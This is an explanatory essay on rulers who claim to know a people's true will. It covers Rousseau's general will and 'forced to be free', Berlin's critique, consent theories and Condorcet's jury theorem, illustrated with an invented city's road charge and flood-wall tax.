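# Rulers Who Claim to Know the People's True Will: Rousseau's General Will, Berlin's Critique and AI Models of Citizens' Preferences

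## What does it mean to claim to know what a people really wants?

Rulers sometimes defend a policy by saying that it is what the people really want, even though most of them say otherwise. This is a claim to authority, because it is offered as a reason to obey. Such a ruler appeals to a will that lies behind people's votes and may contradict them, whereas a democratic government appeals to the votes themselves. Much of the argument about such claims goes back to two works. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), the authority of law comes from the "general will", the will citizens have as members of a political body, aimed at their common interest. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the text of a 1958 lecture, attacks the idea that people have a rational "real self" whose purposes may override their everyday wishes.

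Suppose the government of a self-governing city of 100 citizens wants to charge drivers for using the main roads at busy hours. It asks everyone, and 62 say they oppose the charge. Nobody has threatened or bribed them, so their answers reflect their actual wishes, meaning what they now want and would say if free to speak. The government announces that the people truly want the charge and introduces it.

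### Four things the government might mean

The announcement could mean any of the following:

1. The charge is good for the citizens.
2. The citizens would support the charge if they knew the facts and thought them through.
3. The citizens already want the charge, without knowing that they do.
4. Because they already want it, making them pay does not coerce them.

The claim about benefit is about how the citizens' lives will go, and it could be true even if none of them ever came to like the charge. The claim about informed support is about what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective or more rational. The claim about a hidden will is that the 62 people who deny wanting the charge already want it today. The claim about coercion is that the government takes away nobody's freedom when it backs an order with a fine.

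Benefiting from a policy is different from supporting it once informed, though people easily confuse the two. A driver might learn that the charge will add some healthy months to her life and still prefer to drive without paying. Another might support the charge after learning the facts, even though it does him no good, because it helps the children who live beside the road.

The hidden will is harder to picture. Its most natural form starts from something a citizen admits to wanting. Suppose a man complains every morning about the traffic. The government believes that only a congestion charge will clear the streets, so it concludes that he wants the charge. But he has only said that he wants less traffic, and the government has assumed that he also wants its means of reducing it.

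Berlin made much the same distinctions. He accepted that people can be blind to their own good, and that coercing them for the sake of justice or public health is sometimes justifiable. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose "if he were something he is not" as what that person chooses now.

### Legitimacy and consent

Whether the city may impose the charge is a question of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority, whether because of tradition, faith in the ruler or trust in the legality of its rules. Philosophers mostly use it normatively, for a regime that has a right to rule, or at least a sound justification for using force, whatever its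 subjects believe. A government could therefore be legitimate in Weber's sense but not in the normative sense if skilful propaganda persuaded people to believe in its authority.

Legitimacy in the normative sense also differs from having good policies. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state which imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, no matter how just that order is. If he is right, proof that the road charge benefits all 100 citizens would not show that the government had a right to impose it.

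One old answer is that the right to rule comes from consent. Actual consent is agreement that people have given, either expressly, as in a vote or an oath, or tacitly, as by continuing to live under a government. It does not require every citizen to agree to every law. Rousseau observed that majority voting is itself a convention that "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least", meaning that everyone must at some point have agreed to accept the majority's decision. Suppose the 100 citizens once agreed that an elected council should settle taxes. The council might then have actual consent for a charge that 62 of them dislike, without having to claim to know what they truly want.

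David Hume objected that hardly any state began with an agreement and that most began in violence. Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), agreed that the social contract had never happened and turned it into a test for lawmakers. A law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. Kant gives the example of a war tax. If it falls on all subjects in proportion, they may not call it unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since the war might be unavoidable. If it falls on some landowners and spares others of the same class, it is unjust, because a whole people could never agree to it. By this standard, the road charge could be just despite the 62 objections, but it would be unjust if the ministers' friends were exempt.

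Kant's test is an early form of hypothetical consent, meaning consent that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Strictly, Kant asks what a people *could* accept, which is easier to satisfy than what it *would* accept. He tells the lawmaker to treat each citizen "as if" he had consented, which is quite different from claiming that citizens have already consented without knowing it.

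The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that an imagined agreement justifies very little by itself. He was criticising John Rawls, who had argued for two principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday she finds out what it is worth. A court cannot make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday because she would have agreed to that price on Monday.

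The painting is an imperfect match for the road charge, since the government appeals to what people would say if they knew more, whereas the owner would have agreed because she knew less. Dworkin's poker example fits better. Two people find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, and one proposes throwing the hand in because the other would have accepted that rule before play. Dworkin says the real argument is that the rule is fair and sensible, and the imagined agreement adds nothing of substance. Similarly, the claim "you would agree if you knew the facts" relies on the facts, and the government could simply present them to the 62.

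Dworkin accepted that what someone would have said can matter. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion on the grounds that he would probably agree, because his will already inclines that way and he loses nothing by not being asked. The 62 citizens, by contrast, were able to answer and have done so.

Defenders of hypothetical consent can accept much of this. In his later work, Rawls asked whether citizens, as reasonable people, could endorse the essentials of a constitution, but he did not apply that test to every tax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund goes further and argues that a refusal to consent is itself invalid under certain conditions. The political philosopher Jean Hampton thought that hypothetical consent implies a "Platonic conception of political authority", a reference to the philosopher kings in Plato's *Republic*,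 who rule because they are especially moral and virtuous.

### Representation, expert advice and open paternalism

Governments often do unpopular things without claiming to know anybody's true will. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not take instructions from them. He said that a representative owes his constituents his judgment and betrays them if he "sacrifices it" to their opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls this the trustee's view of the job, whereas a delegate follows the preferences constituents express.

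In his speech, Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to be superior to his. He claimed authority for his own judgment, but he left Bristol's voters to say what they wanted and never suggested that they secretly agreed with him. They could also act on their disagreement. By 1780 Burke had caused so much discontent in Bristol that he could not win, and he withdrew from the poll, though a patron, Lord Rockingham, provided him with a safe seat.

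The political theorist Hanna Pitkin proposed judging representatives by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' preferences. A trustee who favoured the road charge would tell the 62 that they were wrong, explain why, and face them at the next election. A government that claims to be carrying out their true will can say that it has not gone against their wishes and so has nothing to explain. Some politicians act on what they expect voters to reward at the next election, which the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls anticipatory representation. Voters can prove that guess wrong when they vote, but a claim about their true will is not a forecast that they can test in this way.

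According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, an expert gives people reasons to believe something but leaves them free to ignore the advice, while political authorities are normally thought to impose duties. A traffic engineer can tell the city that the charge will shorten journeys by ten minutes, and citizens can believe this but still vote no because they dislike paying or think the burden unfair. Berlin remarked that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, fit for "experts or machines". A government that claims to know the people's true will has declared that they agree on ends, so it can leave the remaining questions to experts.

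Paternalism comes closest, and the differences are finer. It is interference with people, against their will, on the ground that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* breaks the idea into three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and the one who does it does so only in the belief that it will benefit the person. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a familiar example. (Many arguments for road charges are not paternalist at all. They appeal to the fumes and delay that drivers impose on others, and need no theory of what the drivers want.)

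An open paternalist admits to all three conditions. The city could tell the 62 that it will charge them despite their objections, for the sake of their lungs. It would then owe them a justification, and on John Stuart Mill's view the government would bear the burden of proof, because they are adults of sound mind. When the city instead says that they already want the charge, it treats a hidden wish as consent and no longer admits to acting without consent. When it adds that the charge therefore coerces nobody, it also stops admitting to any interference with liberty. By its own description, it has done nothing paternalistic and owes the 62 no justification for overriding them.

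The claim about informed support does not have to lead to that conclusion, because it is also compatible with soft paternalism, which Mill illustrates with a damaged bridge. If a man is about to walk onto the bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands, others may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. Under the same principle, the city would publish the facts, ask the 100 again and accept their second answer.

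### Why the claim appeals to rulers

Few governments want to admit that they treat citizens as children. Kant called a government that did so, even out of benevolence, the greatest despotism conceivable. A ruler who claims to know the people's true will can avoid the admission, because the claim lets the ruler reject the people's answer and still speak of popular rule. The city's ministers can go on saying that the people govern, and can discount the 62 answers as mistakes the citizens made about their own wishes.

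That language is useful to rulers. Weber thought that an order people have faith in is more stable than one they follow from self-interest or habit, so a ruler who persuades citizens that an unwelcome law is really theirs may need fewer police to enforce it. The word "freedom" can serve the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes how twentieth-century dictators, most notably in the Soviet Union, claimed that they, rather than the liberal West, were the true champions of freedom. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin said part of the attraction is that if being free means that the source of authority lies in oneself, or in one's nation or Church, then it hardly matters how much control there is.

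A ruler can make such a claim sincerely. People do vote on bad information, and some of the 62 may believe, wrongly, that the money will leave the city. Rousseau wrote that the people is never corrupted but "is often deceived". But a sincere government, like a cynical one, can give the same reply to any result. If 90 citizens, or all 100, had opposed the charge, the ministers could have said exactly what they said about the 62.

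### From 1762 to the present

Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that power may be transmitted, "but not the will", which is an obstacle for any ruler who wants to use the book to claim to know the people's true will. The Jacobins, the radical party of Maximilien Robespierre, governed revolutionary France in 1793 and 1794. In the introduction to his translation of Rousseau, the English socialist G. D. H. Cole judged that the statesmen of the Revolution had studied Rousseau carefully but seemed often to have misunderstood him. Berlin gave his lecture in 1958, during the Cold War, when he took up the Oxford chair that Cole had been the first to hold.

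Software can now predict citizens' preferences from data about them. With such a system, the government of the invented city could announce, without asking anyone a second time, that 58 of its 100 citizens would back the road charge after reading the evidence.

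## What did Rousseau mean by the general will, and how does it differ from the will of all?

For Rousseau, the general will aims at the citizens' common interest, and they express it in laws that apply to everyone. The will of all is only the sum of what the same citizens want for their private interests. A baker's support for a law against underweight loaves belongs to the general will if he wants the law because it is good for the city. If he also hopes that the inspectors will leave his own shop alone, that hope is part of the will of all.

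The phrase "general will" predates Rousseau. Montesquieu used it in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) for the will that a legislature expresses. In an article on natural right for the *Encyclopédie* (1755), Denis Diderot used it for the will of the whole human race, which he thought anyone could find by reasoning calmly about what people may demand of one another. For Rousseau, the general will belonged to a single people, who found it by voting.

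### Obeying only oneself

People who live together need one another's help, and this dependence seems to leave each person subject to other people's wills and so unfree. *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau’s General Will* (Hatch, 2024) starts from this problem. Rousseau wanted a form of association that protects every member with the strength of all, but in which each may "still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before".

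His solution looks at first like the opposite of freedom, since each person hands over all his rights to the whole community. Rousseau argues that this is safe because everyone does the same. Nobody has an interest in making the terms harsh when he must live under them himself, and each person gains over the others exactly the right that he gives them over himself. (He later softens this, saying that people give up only what the community needs to control. But he leaves the community to decide what that is.)

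The social contract creates a body with as many members as the assembly has votes. Rousseau calls this body the Sovereign when it makes law, and its members subjects when they obey it. The government only carries out the law. A person's private will may conflict with the general will he has as a citizen, for instance when he wants the rights of citizenship without its duties. Rousseau lets the community compel such a person to obey, and says that a citizen may in this way be "forced to be free".

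### The pluses and minuses

Rousseau explains the difference between the two wills arithmetically. The will of all is made up of private wishes. If we remove from these "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", he says, the general will remains as the sum of the differences.

Suppose the 100 citizens of the invented city belong to ten trades with ten members each. Every trade wants a new road and a tax exemption for itself. The will of all is the road plus all ten exemptions. But each exemption has ten citizens for it and 90 against it, since the 90 would have to make up the lost tax. The exemptions cancel, leaving a road that everyone pays for. Rousseau adds in a note that the interests of all come to agree by opposing the interest of each, much as nine trades here unite against the tenth.

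The arithmetic is less clear than the example suggests. Rousseau does not explain what counts as a plus or how to measure one person's wish against another's. He also calls the result a sum of *differences*, although the road is the one thing the trades agree on. And private wishes may not cancel out. If seven trades want to push the whole cost onto the other three, subtraction leaves a plan that suits 70 citizens at the expense of 30.

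In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), a debate about how to read Rousseau on voting, the philosopher David Estlund suggests that the passage may be about bias. On this reading, each voter leans a little towards his own interest when he judges what is good for everyone, and in a large assembly these small errors tend to cancel out because they point in different directions. This explains the cancelling better, but it treats the pluses and minuses as mistakes about the common good, whereas Rousseau was writing about private wishes.

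Even a unanimous vote may not express the general will. Rousseau thought near-agreement was usually a sign of a healthy state, but he noticed that citizens also agree when they have lost their liberty and vote from fear or flattery. His example comes from Tacitus. Under the emperor Otho, Roman senators cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius, if he came to power, could not know what each of them had said.

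### Why laws must come from all and apply to all

For Rousseau, a will is general only if it comes from all the citizens and applies to all of them. It doesn't have to be unanimous, but the assembly must count every vote, because excluding anyone destroys its generality.

Rousseau's demand that the general will apply to all relies on self-interest. He writes that everyone who votes for the good of "each" thinks of himself as included. A citizen voting on a tax that he will also pay has a selfish reason to make it fair. He has no such reason when the vote concerns only one neighbour. The neighbour is then one party to a dispute and the public is the other, so the majority would be judging its own case.

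It follows that the general will cannot decide matters concerning a named person or a single event. When the people of Athens honoured one man and punished another by decree, Rousseau thought they were acting as magistrates and no longer as Sovereign. A law may create privileges or set up a monarchy, but it cannot name who gets the privileges or who becomes king. So the city's assembly could charge everyone who drives at busy hours, but fining a particular driver under that law would be the government's job.

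This protects people less than Rousseau hoped. He allows a law to divide citizens into classes and set the qualifications for each, so a drafter can describe a class that only one person fits. The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld, replying to Estlund and Waldron, mention a revision of the American income tax code that showed how seemingly general rules can be tailored to one individual or company.

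### Why nobody can will on the people's behalf

Rousseau would not let a ruler make the laws, even a wise one who promised to make only general laws in the common interest. The ruler's will may agree with the general will on some question, but nothing guarantees that the agreement will last, because one person's will tends towards partiality and the general will towards equality. The people can say that it wants what he wants now, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because no will can bind itself in advance. If the people simply promised to obey him, it would have a master and would no longer be a people.

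Elected deputies cannot will on the people's behalf either. They are stewards who may prepare business, but any law "the people has not ratified in person" is void. Rousseau thought the English were free only while electing a Parliament and became slaves as soon as they had done so. By this standard, Burke could not legitimately make laws for Bristol on his own judgment, and neither could a delegate who followed his instructions exactly. Rousseau says the people can and should have others carry out the laws, which takes only force.

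According to Hatch, the philosopher Joshua Cohen thinks that direct participation is a practical safeguard that keeps popular sovereignty stable, not part of what sovereignty means. Hatch objects that Rousseau would then have called deputies unreliable, but he instead says that they "are not and cannot be" the people's representatives. Hatch gives the example of two partners who share an idea of what is good for their household. One of them, acting on it, replaces the television without telling the other. The purchase may be exactly what both would have wanted, but it is odd to say that *they* decided to buy it.

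I think Hatch is more convincing, because Rousseau says that will cannot be transferred and then adds, as a further point, that a ruler's will is unreliable.

For Rousseau, a ruler's order can pass as the general will without a vote only if the people are free to oppose it and do not, in which case he takes their silence as consent. He knew that a ruler could easily abuse this by relying on "a silence he does not allow to be broken". The decemvirs, ten magistrates whom the Romans elected for one year and kept on for a second, tried to hold on to power by forbidding the assemblies to meet. Rousseau's remedy was assemblies that met on fixed dates without a summons, so that a government could stop them only by openly breaking the law. They were to open with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave the present officials in charge. He admitted that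 he could not see how the people could keep their sovereignty this way unless the city was very small.

### What the voters are asked

Once everyone has agreed to the original contract, the majority's vote binds the rest. This seems to bring the problem back, because a citizen who voted against a law must now obey other people.

Rousseau replies that this misunderstands the question before the assembly. Each citizen votes on whether a proposal conforms to the general will, which is his own will, rather than on whether he approves of it. A citizen on the losing side was therefore mistaken about what the general will was. If his opinion had won, Rousseau says, he would have achieved the opposite of what he willed, and then he would not have been free.

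In the road charge case, the city asked people whether they opposed the charge, and a driver who said yes may have been thinking only of his own money. So Rousseau could agree with the ministers that 62 objections do not settle what the general will is. But he would then ask the same 100 people the proper question, whether the charge accords with the general will. He wrote that good order in an assembly means always putting the question to the general will, with "the answer always given by it". If 62 of them voted no again, the ministers and the other 38 citizens would have been mistaken about the general will.

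For Rousseau, a vote count reveals the general will only if the majority still has the qualities of the general will. Once the majority loses them, nobody is free, whichever side they take. He also argues that votes on more serious questions should come closer to unanimity, though a majority of one is enough when the assembly must decide at once.

It is still not obvious why losing a vote should show that someone was wrong rather than outnumbered. Hatch answers that a good citizen wants above all for the citizens to decide together, so his will on a law is incomplete until the votes are counted. He compares the citizen to a musician who adjusts her tempo to another player's. If she wants a performance that belongs to both of them, the adjustment does not defeat her will. That may be a fair account of what Rousseau hoped citizens would become, but it gives no reason to think that the majority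 has judged the common interest correctly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

That reason may come from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. In *Rousseau's General Will* (1988), Grofman and Feld connected it with the voting passage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem deals with majority votes between two options, such as guilty and innocent, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. It also assumes that one option is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results.

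In the simplest version, every voter has the same chance of picking the correct option, and whether one voter gets it right has no effect on the chances of another. If that chance is 55%, a majority of three voters is right about 57% of the time, because two can outvote one who errs. A majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 over 99.9% of the time. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, these percentages become the chances that the majority is wrong.

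This gives the losing side a reason to reconsider. If a citizen believes that each of her fellow citizens is slightly more likely than not to judge the common interest correctly, and most of 1,001 of them disagree with her, she has strong evidence that she misjudged it.

These figures depend heavily on voters judging independently, which offers one explanation of Rousseau's hostility to factions. He wanted no "partial society" within the state or, failing that, many of equal size. He argued that where factions form, each in effect casts a single vote, however many citizens belong to it. Suppose 1,001 voters split into eleven blocs of 91, and each bloc copies a leader who is right 55% of the time. The assembly then has only eleven independent opinions, and its majority is right about 63% of the time.

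Estlund doubted that this was Rousseau's main worry. A faction might take a vote among its own members, which could make its party line more likely to be right than the average member. Grofman and Feld calculated how much such factions would reduce an assembly's accuracy. If nine equally reliable voters divide into three groups of three, and each group votes as its majority decides, accuracy falls by at most slightly over two percentage points. If five of the nine form a controlling bloc and each voter is right 60% of the time, it falls from 73% to 68%.

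Estlund's more important point, which Grofman and Feld accepted, was that members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction, and no theorem can combine their votes with other people's opinions about what is good for the city. Six of the ten trades could pass their own exemptions by 60 votes to 40, and all 60 voters might have judged correctly what was good for their six trades.

Rousseau also wrote that an informed people would always decide well if the citizens "had no communication one with another", which can sound like a ban on debate. Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied that citizens can debate and still judge independently. A citizen loses her independence if she votes yes because another does, but not if an argument convinces her. Estlund pointed out that in 1764 Rousseau described people stating their views and giving reasons before they voted.

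The assumption about competence is harder to defend. Waldron found little sign that Rousseau expected the average voter to do better than chance. Rousseau called the people a "blind multitude" that often does not know what it wills, which is why he wanted a Legislator to draft its first laws. Condorcet thought that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, and that shared prejudices could make voters do worse than chance.

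A ruler could try to exploit this. If the citizens are right only 45% of the time, he would do very well by holding a large vote and doing the opposite. But he could know their success rate only if he already knew the correct answers, and the citizens have no reason to accept that he does. Dietrich and Spiekermann also warn against the opposite error of treating huge groups as infallible. They argue that this claim depends on unjustified premises, and that competence and independence are in tension. They do defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

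### The democratic and transcendent readings

*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) rejects this use of the theorem. It argues that for Rousseau the majority's opinion makes the general will what it is, rather than just being strong evidence of it. If so, a voter can't have a 55% chance of finding the correct answer, because there is no correct answer independent of the majority's opinion.

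Rousseau's writings support two conceptions of the general will, which the philosopher Christopher Bertram calls democratic and transcendent in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will* (2012). In the democratic conception, the general will is what the citizens decide together under proper conditions. In the transcendent conception, it is a fact about their common interest that exists even if nobody recognizes it.

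The democratic reading fits Rousseau's statement that the general will "is found by counting votes" and his insistence that every citizen take part. But it is hard to say what the proper conditions are. Hatch discusses Gopal Sreenivasan's list, which requires that the subject be perfectly general, the result apply equally to all, and all citizens take part and think for themselves. Citizens could meet all these conditions and still choose badly, but Rousseau says that the general will is always right.

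The transcendent reading easily explains that claim. It also explains why Rousseau calls the general will "constant, unalterable and pure" even in a corrupt state, where a man who sells his vote still wants the common good but answers a different question when he votes. It doesn't explain why everyone must vote. If the common interest is there to be found, a small committee might find it just as well. Hatch combines the two readings by treating the general will as a capacity that citizens share, which requires both a common aim and a common procedure for deciding how to pursue it.

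A ruler's claim to know what the people really want depends heavily on which reading is right. On the democratic reading, there is no general will on a question until the citizens have decided it, so the ruler cannot know it better than they do. He might rightly object that a vote took place under bad conditions, but that would only be a reason to hold another vote under better ones. Hatch's combined reading gives him no more room to act alone, since a ruler who does so is in the position of the partner who bought the television.

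On the transcendent reading, the general will exists before anyone votes, and a majority can be wrong about it. Someone else, possibly the ruler, might then see it more clearly. This conception of the general will worried the historian Jacob Talmon, who saw Rousseau as a source of "totalitarian democracy".

Even so, a ruler who adopts the transcendent reading has to disregard much of what Rousseau wrote. The ministers might be right that the road charge serves the common interest of all 100 citizens, but Rousseau would still deny that their order was a law. He held that we cannot be sure one person's will matches the general will until it has been put to "the free vote of the ...", and he applied this even to the Legislator, whose wisdom he did not doubt.

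## What did Rousseau mean by "forced to be free"?

The phrase comes from a chapter of *The Social Contract* about what would hold citizens to their agreement once they had made it. Rousseau imagines a man who treats what he owes the community as a gift. The man tells himself that withholding his contribution would hurt others less than making it would burden him, and that the state is not a real person anyway. He wants a citizen's rights without the duties, and Rousseau thinks that such an injustice would ruin the body politic if it continued. The contract therefore tacitly commits "the whole body" to compelling obedience from anyone who refuses to obey the general will. This means, he says, that such a person "will be forced to be free".

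Rousseau's reason is that compulsion is the condition that gives each citizen to his country and so secures him "against all personal dependence", meaning subjection to another individual. The encyclopedia article *General Will* notes that "forced to be free" has a reputation for being authoritarian, but that fewer readers notice how the passage continues.

The man in Rousseau's example understands the common interest but would like other people to pay for it. Oxford University Press' *Key thinker*, a textbook summary, instead takes Rousseau to mean that people too "pig-headed" to see their real interest should be made to see it. But the community compels the man to obey, not to agree. A citizen who pays a tax under protest has done all that the passage requires, and she can go on arguing for repeal. Rousseau says in the same chapter that no law can bind the people as a body, not even the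 social contract.

Suppose the invented city votes by 60 to 40 to build a flood wall and pay for it with a tax of ten coins each. Marc votes for the tax and then hides his coins from the collector. Claire votes against it because she thinks the wall will not hold, and when she loses she refuses to pay. Rousseau would compel both of them to pay, but it is much less clear how this would make either of them free.

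### Natural, civil and moral liberty

In the next chapter Rousseau distinguishes three kinds of liberty. Natural liberty is the right to anything a person can get, limited only by his own strength. Christopher Bertram notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* that this right may be worth almost nothing where many people compete for the same things. Civil liberty is limited by the general will, and it comes with secure property in place of mere possession. Moral liberty is mastery of oneself, which Rousseau describes as obeying a law we prescribe to ourselves. He calls acting on appetite alone slavery. He then drops the subject, remarking that he has already said too much about it and that the philosophical meaning of "liberty" is not his concern here.

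Bertram finds a fourth kind, which he calls republican freedom. A person has it when the law protects him from being subject to another individual's will, as a slave or a serf is. Rousseau never names it, and Bertram says that Rousseau endorses it explicitly only in unpublished notes and in *Letters from the Mountains*. But Bertram thinks it is clearly implicit in the remark about personal dependence.

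### Holding people to a bargain

On the free-rider reading, force upholds a bargain that everyone wants, including the person who breaks it. Say that each coin spent on the wall prevents three coins' worth of flood damage, spread evenly over the 100 citizens. Marc's ten coins would prevent damage worth 30 coins, but only 0.3 of that would have fallen on him. Hiding his money therefore leaves him 9.7 coins better off. If all 100 citizens do the same, there is no wall, and each of them saves ten coins and suffers 30 coins' worth of damage. So Marc would rather have everyone pay, himself included, than have nobody pay. (His excuse that the others will hardly miss his money is true of each neighbour, who loses 0.3 coins. Together they lose 29.7, almost three times what he saves.)

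This fits the man Rousseau describes. Hatch quotes a later passage in which such a person thinks his share of the public harm is nothing beside the private gain he seeks, but otherwise wants the public good as much as anyone. Rousseau justifies punishment similarly. He argues that we consent to the death penalty for murderers so that nobody will murder us, and that none of us expects to hang. Bertram also points out that selfish citizens might be able to will good laws without being moved to obey them.

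Claire is a harder case for the free-rider reading. She expects the wall to fail, so she thinks she is paying ten coins for nothing and isn't trying to get a wall at her neighbours' expense. The reading therefore has to rely on her earlier agreement to accept majority votes. Claire benefits when other people obey laws that she supported and they opposed, so she owes them the same. Rousseau lets citizens leave their state, but not to escape their obligations, so she could not resign from the city on the day the tax fell due.

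The reading explains why it is fair to compel Marc, and perhaps Claire, but not why Rousseau calls them free. A court that makes a merchant pay his debts may be treating him justly, and he may well prefer to live where people pay what they owe, but nobody would say the court had liberated him. In a footnote, Rousseau approves of the Genoese putting the word "Liberty" over their prisons and on the chains of their galley slaves, because, he says, only criminals prevent the citizen from being free. That is a reason to think the chains make other people free, but it doesn't show that they make the man wearing them any freer.

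### Protection from private masters

The dependence reading starts from the reason Rousseau gives. Loveless, in *Forced to be Free*, cites the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser, who traces the danger of dependence to cooperation, which makes people adapt their behaviour to the interests of others. If obeying the law were optional, the strongest and richest citizens could most easily ignore it, and everyone else would need their goodwill. Suppose nobody enforces the tax, and the richest man in the city builds a flood wall around the streets he likes. Anyone who wants to stay dry must keep on good terms with him. If the tax is enforced, people can have the wall without depending on him.

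This helps explain why compulsion might free the person who suffers it. The law that compels Marc also compels the rich man, who might otherwise become Marc's master. Marc could reply that he would be just as safe if the collector compelled everyone except him. That would be false if he escaped the tax because the collector was his cousin, since he would then have to keep his cousin happy. But if he has hidden his coins well, he depends on nobody, and making him pay adds more to other people's security than to his own. The general practice of enforcement protects him, but a particular demand for ten coins may do nothing for his freedom.

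This reading fits Claire better than the free-rider one because it doesn't require pretending that she secretly wants the wall. Enforced law protects her from private masters however she voted. But Rousseau had promised that she would obey only herself, and Bertram says that republican freedom does not consist in being subject to one's own will. To keep the promise, Rousseau needs his separate argument that outvoted citizens were mistaken about the general will, and Bertram reports that many commentators find that argument unconvincing.

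Enforcing the law may not end personal dependence either. If Claire works for the rich man and cannot afford to lose her job, she remains in his power even if everyone pays their share for the wall. Rousseau saw this problem and wanted a state with neither rich men nor beggars, because the rich buy public liberty and the poor sell it. Under bad governments, he wrote, legal equality only keeps the poor man poor and the rich man in the position he has usurped.

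### Obeying a higher will

On the higher-will reading, force makes a person follow his own better judgment against his appetites. Cole, in his introduction to Rousseau, compares this to Kant's idea that a man's "higher, more real and more rational will" forces his lower nature to be free. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer gave a similar account in 1932. Thévenon (2014), in *Pride and Virtue in the Political Thought of Jean-Jacques Rousseau*, summarises Cassirer as saying that citizens who follow the general will despite their irrational passions are free in the highest sense, because they are autonomous. Affeldt (1999), in *The Force of Freedom*, also connects the social compact with moral freedom, asking how a "stupid, limited animal" becomes a fully human being who has that freedom.

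Marc fits this reading well because he judged as a citizen that everyone should pay, and his greed now conflicts with that judgment. Rousseau says something close to this in his chapter on law, where he writes that individuals "see the good they reject" and that someone must compel them to bring their wills into line with their reason. The reading also lets us take fairly literally the promise that each person will obey only himself.

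But moral liberty means obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself. If Marc pays only because the collector is at his door, he is acting from fear of a worse loss, which is hardly self-mastery. Force can make him do what his better judgment recommends, but it can't make him do it for that reason. At most it might build a habit that he later accepts as his own.

The reading works badly for Claire. She thought about what was good for the city and voted accordingly, so she seems closer to moral liberty than Marc does. Rousseau describes an outvoted citizen as mistaken, not as a slave to appetite. And Claire can want the common good without wanting this wall. Hatch gives the example of someone who has decided to adopt the best diet, which happens to be the Mediterranean one. In a sense he wills the Mediterranean diet, but if he doesn't know it is the best, he hasn't decided to eat that way.

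Hatch also mentions the commentator John Noone, who distinguishes a person's "actual" will from a "real" will, an idealised version of what the person would have decided with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. Even if Claire would have voted for the wall after reading a better engineering report, she did not read one and voted no.

Thévenon objects that moral liberty is absent from almost all of Rousseau's political writings. He also thinks the Kantian reading makes Rousseau too much of a rationalist, since Rousseau based moral liberty on conscience as well as reason. He argues that Rousseau's politics takes people as they are, driven by their passions, and that republican liberty is in strong tension with moral liberty. Bertram gives moral liberty more weight. He admits that Rousseau presents it almost as an afterthought, but considers it the most direct answer to the problem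 of how a citizen can obey only himself.

Rousseau may well have hoped that good laws would bring people moral liberty, but the dependence reading explains "forced to be free" better because it relies on the reason he gives in the same sentence. It also combines easily with the free-rider reading, which describes the man he has in mind. A community has to stop people from opting out of its laws, or those best able to opt out will end up ruling the rest. Rousseau mentions moral liberty only in the next chapter, as something that might be added "over and above" civil liberty.

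### What a tyrant could take from the phrase

A tyrant would find the higher-will reading the most useful. He could admit that Claire objects to his wall but attribute her objection to her lower self, so that nothing she said could count against him. Berlin later attacked this move. Cole accepted the higher-will reading but would not have allowed this use of it. He wrote that doing what is best for the community does not realise the general will unless the community as a whole has also willed it.

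The other readings are less useful to a tyrant. He might claim that everybody wants peace and that his critics enjoy it without doing their share to maintain it. But Rousseau had already answered the argument that despots provide tranquillity. He wrote that dungeons are tranquil too, and that the Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave lived there quietly while they waited to be eaten. A tyrant who breaks the power of the landlords might claim to have freed the peasants from their masters. But if he answers to nobody, the peasants now depend on him, so they are not free by the standard he appeals to.

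Rousseau's own conditions rule out much more. The ministers who want the road charge cannot say they are forcing the 62 objectors to be free, because the citizens have not voted for a law that the 62 could refuse to obey. If the citizens did pass the charge, the government could collect it from opponents on the same terms as from everyone else. It could not charge them extra for speaking against it, since Rousseau denies that even the Sovereign may burden one subject more than another.

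These conditions restrict who may use force and against whom, but they put no firm limit on how much a majority may demand, since the community decides what it needs to control. Bertram adds that general laws affect everyone alike only if citizens live in broadly similar circumstances. Ten coins may be nothing to the rich man and a month's food to Claire. Rousseau was aware of this, and argued in his "Discourse on Political Economy" that people who have only the necessities of life should pay no tax.

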